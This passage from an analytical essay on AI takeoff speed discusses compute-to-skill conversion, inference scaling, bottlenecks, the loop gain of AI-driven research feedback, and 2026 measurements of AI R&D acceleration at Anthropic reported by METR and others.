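Davidson's gap concerns how many tasks AI can automate, not how skilled it is at each. It is a coincidence that four OOMs at 1.2 SDs each come to 4.8 SDs, about the distance from the median professional to the best. A system that can automate 20% of tasks may do those tasks better than anyone alive and fail completely at the rest, just as models that win programming contests still fail at much ordinary work. To close the gap, AI must become able to do more kinds of work, including many that no exam covers. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the work, so a chip shortage can delay the end of Davidson's takeoff without affecting any single system's skill.

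His gap ends when AI matches human professionals, which is roughly where the crossing to superhuman skill begins. He expected the next stage to take less than a year, because software efficiency was already doubling every year and AI would increase research effort on software more than tenfold. If progress also sped up tenfold, software efficiency would grow by 3 OOMs a year. At Greenblatt's slope, that is a gain of 3.6 SDs, which would take AI well beyond the best professional but cover less than half of the second gap in the table above.

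### Raising skill without a new model

A company can also improve a system's results immediately, without another training run, by giving it more inference compute. Davidson's model includes this option, which is one reason he expects full automation sooner than an earlier forecast that his framework extends.

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one OOM of training compute is worth one to two OOMs of inference. Jones's exchange rate for Hex and the one Ord uses for language models both fall within that range. A hundredfold increase in inference would then be worth one to two OOMs of training compute, or 1.2 to 2.4 SDs at Greenblatt's slope. That is a quarter to a half of the gap between the median professional and the best.

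A company with enough chips to run 20,000 AI researchers could run only 200 if it gave each one a hundred times the compute. This may be worthwhile if the work depends on a few difficult judgements, but it won't help if the company needs thousands of routine experiments. The gain in skill also comes only once, since repeating it would take another hundredfold increase in compute.

Companies have already partly used this option. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

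### What could slow progress

If each OOM of compute adds the same amount of skill, each additional SD of skill requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, which is 6.8 at 1.2 SDs per OOM. Crossing the second gap would then take 32 million times more effective compute. Growth in training compute alone would take almost 11 years to supply that at fivefold per year, and 19 years at 2.5-fold. Power and capital could run short well before then, and Ord's estimates of the cost of reinforcement learning suggest the same.

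This is a strong argument against a fast takeoff driven by chips, but a weaker one against a fast takeoff driven by software, because a better algorithm runs on the chips a company already owns. Even with logarithmic returns, progress can be rapid if the orders of magnitude arrive quickly.

Software research also needs chips, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a public model, and the rest on final training runs. The effect of a chip shortage depends on how well labour can replace experiments. In Greenblatt's equation, ten times more labour with the same chips speeds up software progress 3.5-fold, and a thousand times more speeds it up 45-fold. If labour and experiments were strict complements, like drivers and trucks, extra researchers would soon add nothing.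 Whitfill and Wu tested which description fits AI companies better by looking at how the companies responded to changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

Another difficulty is that algorithmic gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods add 0.40 OOMs a year for the largest models but only 0.18 for small ones, so more than half of the measured progress at the frontier depends on the models being large. Researchers who couldn't increase the size of their models might lose part of that gain, however capable they were. These estimates cover only pretraining, though, and much recent progress has come from later stages, where the effect of scale is less clear.

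AI may also be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose that two necessary steps each use half of a training budget, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls to 50.5% of the original, a gain of slightly less than twofold. Even if that step became free, the gain would only be twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can also improve the other step. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

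In the model, more capable AI eases the shortage of chips by earning money that companies can spend on more computers. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, though investors still pay for much of their spending. But factories and power stations take time to build, so this feedback takes effect more slowly than improvements in software.

### Weaker systems come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues for a slow takeoff on the grounds that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will build one that is slightly worse. People will use the weaker system wherever it is worth the cost, so the world will already be changing quickly when the stronger one arrives. The stronger system will also have to compete with an economy that already has very capable AI. This argument doesn't depend on a shortage of chips.

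Under Christiano's unusual definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. A slow takeoff in this sense could therefore include a crossing that counts as fast in the table above, provided that less capable AI had already transformed the economy.

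The main weakness of the argument is that companies may not deploy their best systems widely. If an AI company kept its strongest models for its own research, the economy could change little while the models improved rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way this might happen, in which progress accelerates in narrow abilities, such as optimising code and algorithms, without carrying over to work where results are harder to check. That would be enough for the feedback loop, but economic growth requires broader abilities.

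That kind of acceleration would look fast inside the company and slow outside it. But unless broad abilities followed, it wouldn't produce a system that was superhuman in most professions.

### When feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI's contribution to research would keep accelerating progress even if companies stopped adding people and chips. The strength of the loop, from better algorithms to more capable models to more research effort and back, is the product of its three steps:

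loop gain = return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency

Progress accelerates by itself if the loop gain is greater than 1. The researchers take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and estimate that it rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. The loop gain then exceeds 1 if each additional point increases research effort by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point has increased research effort by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives a loop gain of about 0.6. In the AI Futures Model, the loop gain from taste alone is about 0.8.

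The result is sensitive to the estimates behind it. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Ho's 2026 estimate, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is 42%. A flatter slope of the index would also raise the threshold, to about 26% at the roughly 9 points per OOM that Meta's LLaMA models gained.

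This condition does not require AI to match the best researchers. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress likewise becomes self-amplifying at a stability threshold, where the gain from AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of research, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

As in the AI Futures Model, feedback too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster while companies keep adding people and chips. If effective compute grows at some pace, the feedback adds the loop gain times that pace. Solving for the pace gives

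eventual pace = pace without feedback / (1 − loop gain)

At a constant loop gain of 0.6, progress would eventually run at 2.5 times the original pace, or 3 OOMs a year instead of 1.2. Reaching Greenblatt's six OOMs a year would require a loop gain of 0.8.

### Measurements from 2026

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up the company's research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below twofold and a higher figure described as plausible. METR, which read the confidential version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

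METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. If points on that index track OOMs of effective compute, the pace has risen from 1.2 to about 2.3 OOMs a year. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, crossing from the median professional to the best would then take about 1.6 years, and crossing to strongly superhuman skill would take 3.3 years.

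The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but he finds that explanation untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Most of the evidence also concerns well-defined tasks, where the narrow kind of acceleration would appear first.

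Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

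METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that the figure was uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and that it found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

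Research compute matters too, however, not just training compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that growth, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The share is so sensitive to this growth because, in Greenblatt's equation, labour accounts for only 55% of the speed-up if labour and research compute grow by the same factor. Applied to METR's 80%, that gives 44%.

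If AI labour caused nearly all of the acceleration, that acceleration could continue with the chips Anthropic already has. If experiments caused half of the acceleration, progress would slow once the supply of research compute stopped growing faster than it used to.

Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling the overall pace also takes much more than doubling research labour, because AI assistance doesn't directly provide more chips or data. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, software would have to improve 3.2 times as fast to raise the total pace 1.9-fold. Greenblatt's equation suggests that this would take about eight times as much labour if research compute stayed on its earlier trend, but only about 3.4 times as much if the company had three times the research compute that trend would have provided.

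Anthropic employees reported being around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. That would be more than enough, if it were accurate and applied to the whole research process. OpenAI researchers were asked how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and their median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply labour by only about 1.7. The companies use different models, and the OpenAI researchers may have assumed that they would still have weaker tools, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. People probably overestimate their own productivity gains, or measure them on the tasks where AI helps most.

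OpenAI's figures show that agents working alone have improved rapidly from a low level. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. We would expect this unevenness if the growth-spurt argument is right, although the weaker skills may catch up.

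The acceleration surprised some people who expect a fast takeoff. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's figure of 1.9 isn't evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too. In the formula above, a loop gain of about 0.5 would be enough to produce a speed-up of that size. To establish whether the loop gain has passed 1, researchers would have to measure how much each improvement in the models adds to research effort while holding people and chips constant.

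### More skill, less difference

A system that gains many SDs in skill doesn't necessarily achieve much more. If the best professionals already succeed at a task 99% of the time, a system 6 SDs better can raise the success rate by at most one percentage point. Greenblatt expects steeply diminishing returns like this in some fields, and suggests checking for them by comparing what the best people achieve with what merely good people, around 2 SDs above average, achieve.

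AI research looks promising by that test, because the best researchers get much more out of the same compute than others do. But 6 SDs beyond the best researcher is a larger gap than the one between the median researcher and the best, and returns to skill that hold across the human range could end soon after it.

Greenblatt's six-OOM year ends with an AI workforce of 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed. He still thinks this workforce would have about a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, technological progress as transformative as an extreme form of molecular manufacturing. He is very unsure of this estimate, which reflects the number and speed of the copies as well as their skill.

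AI's economic effects so far have been much smaller than its gains on tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.
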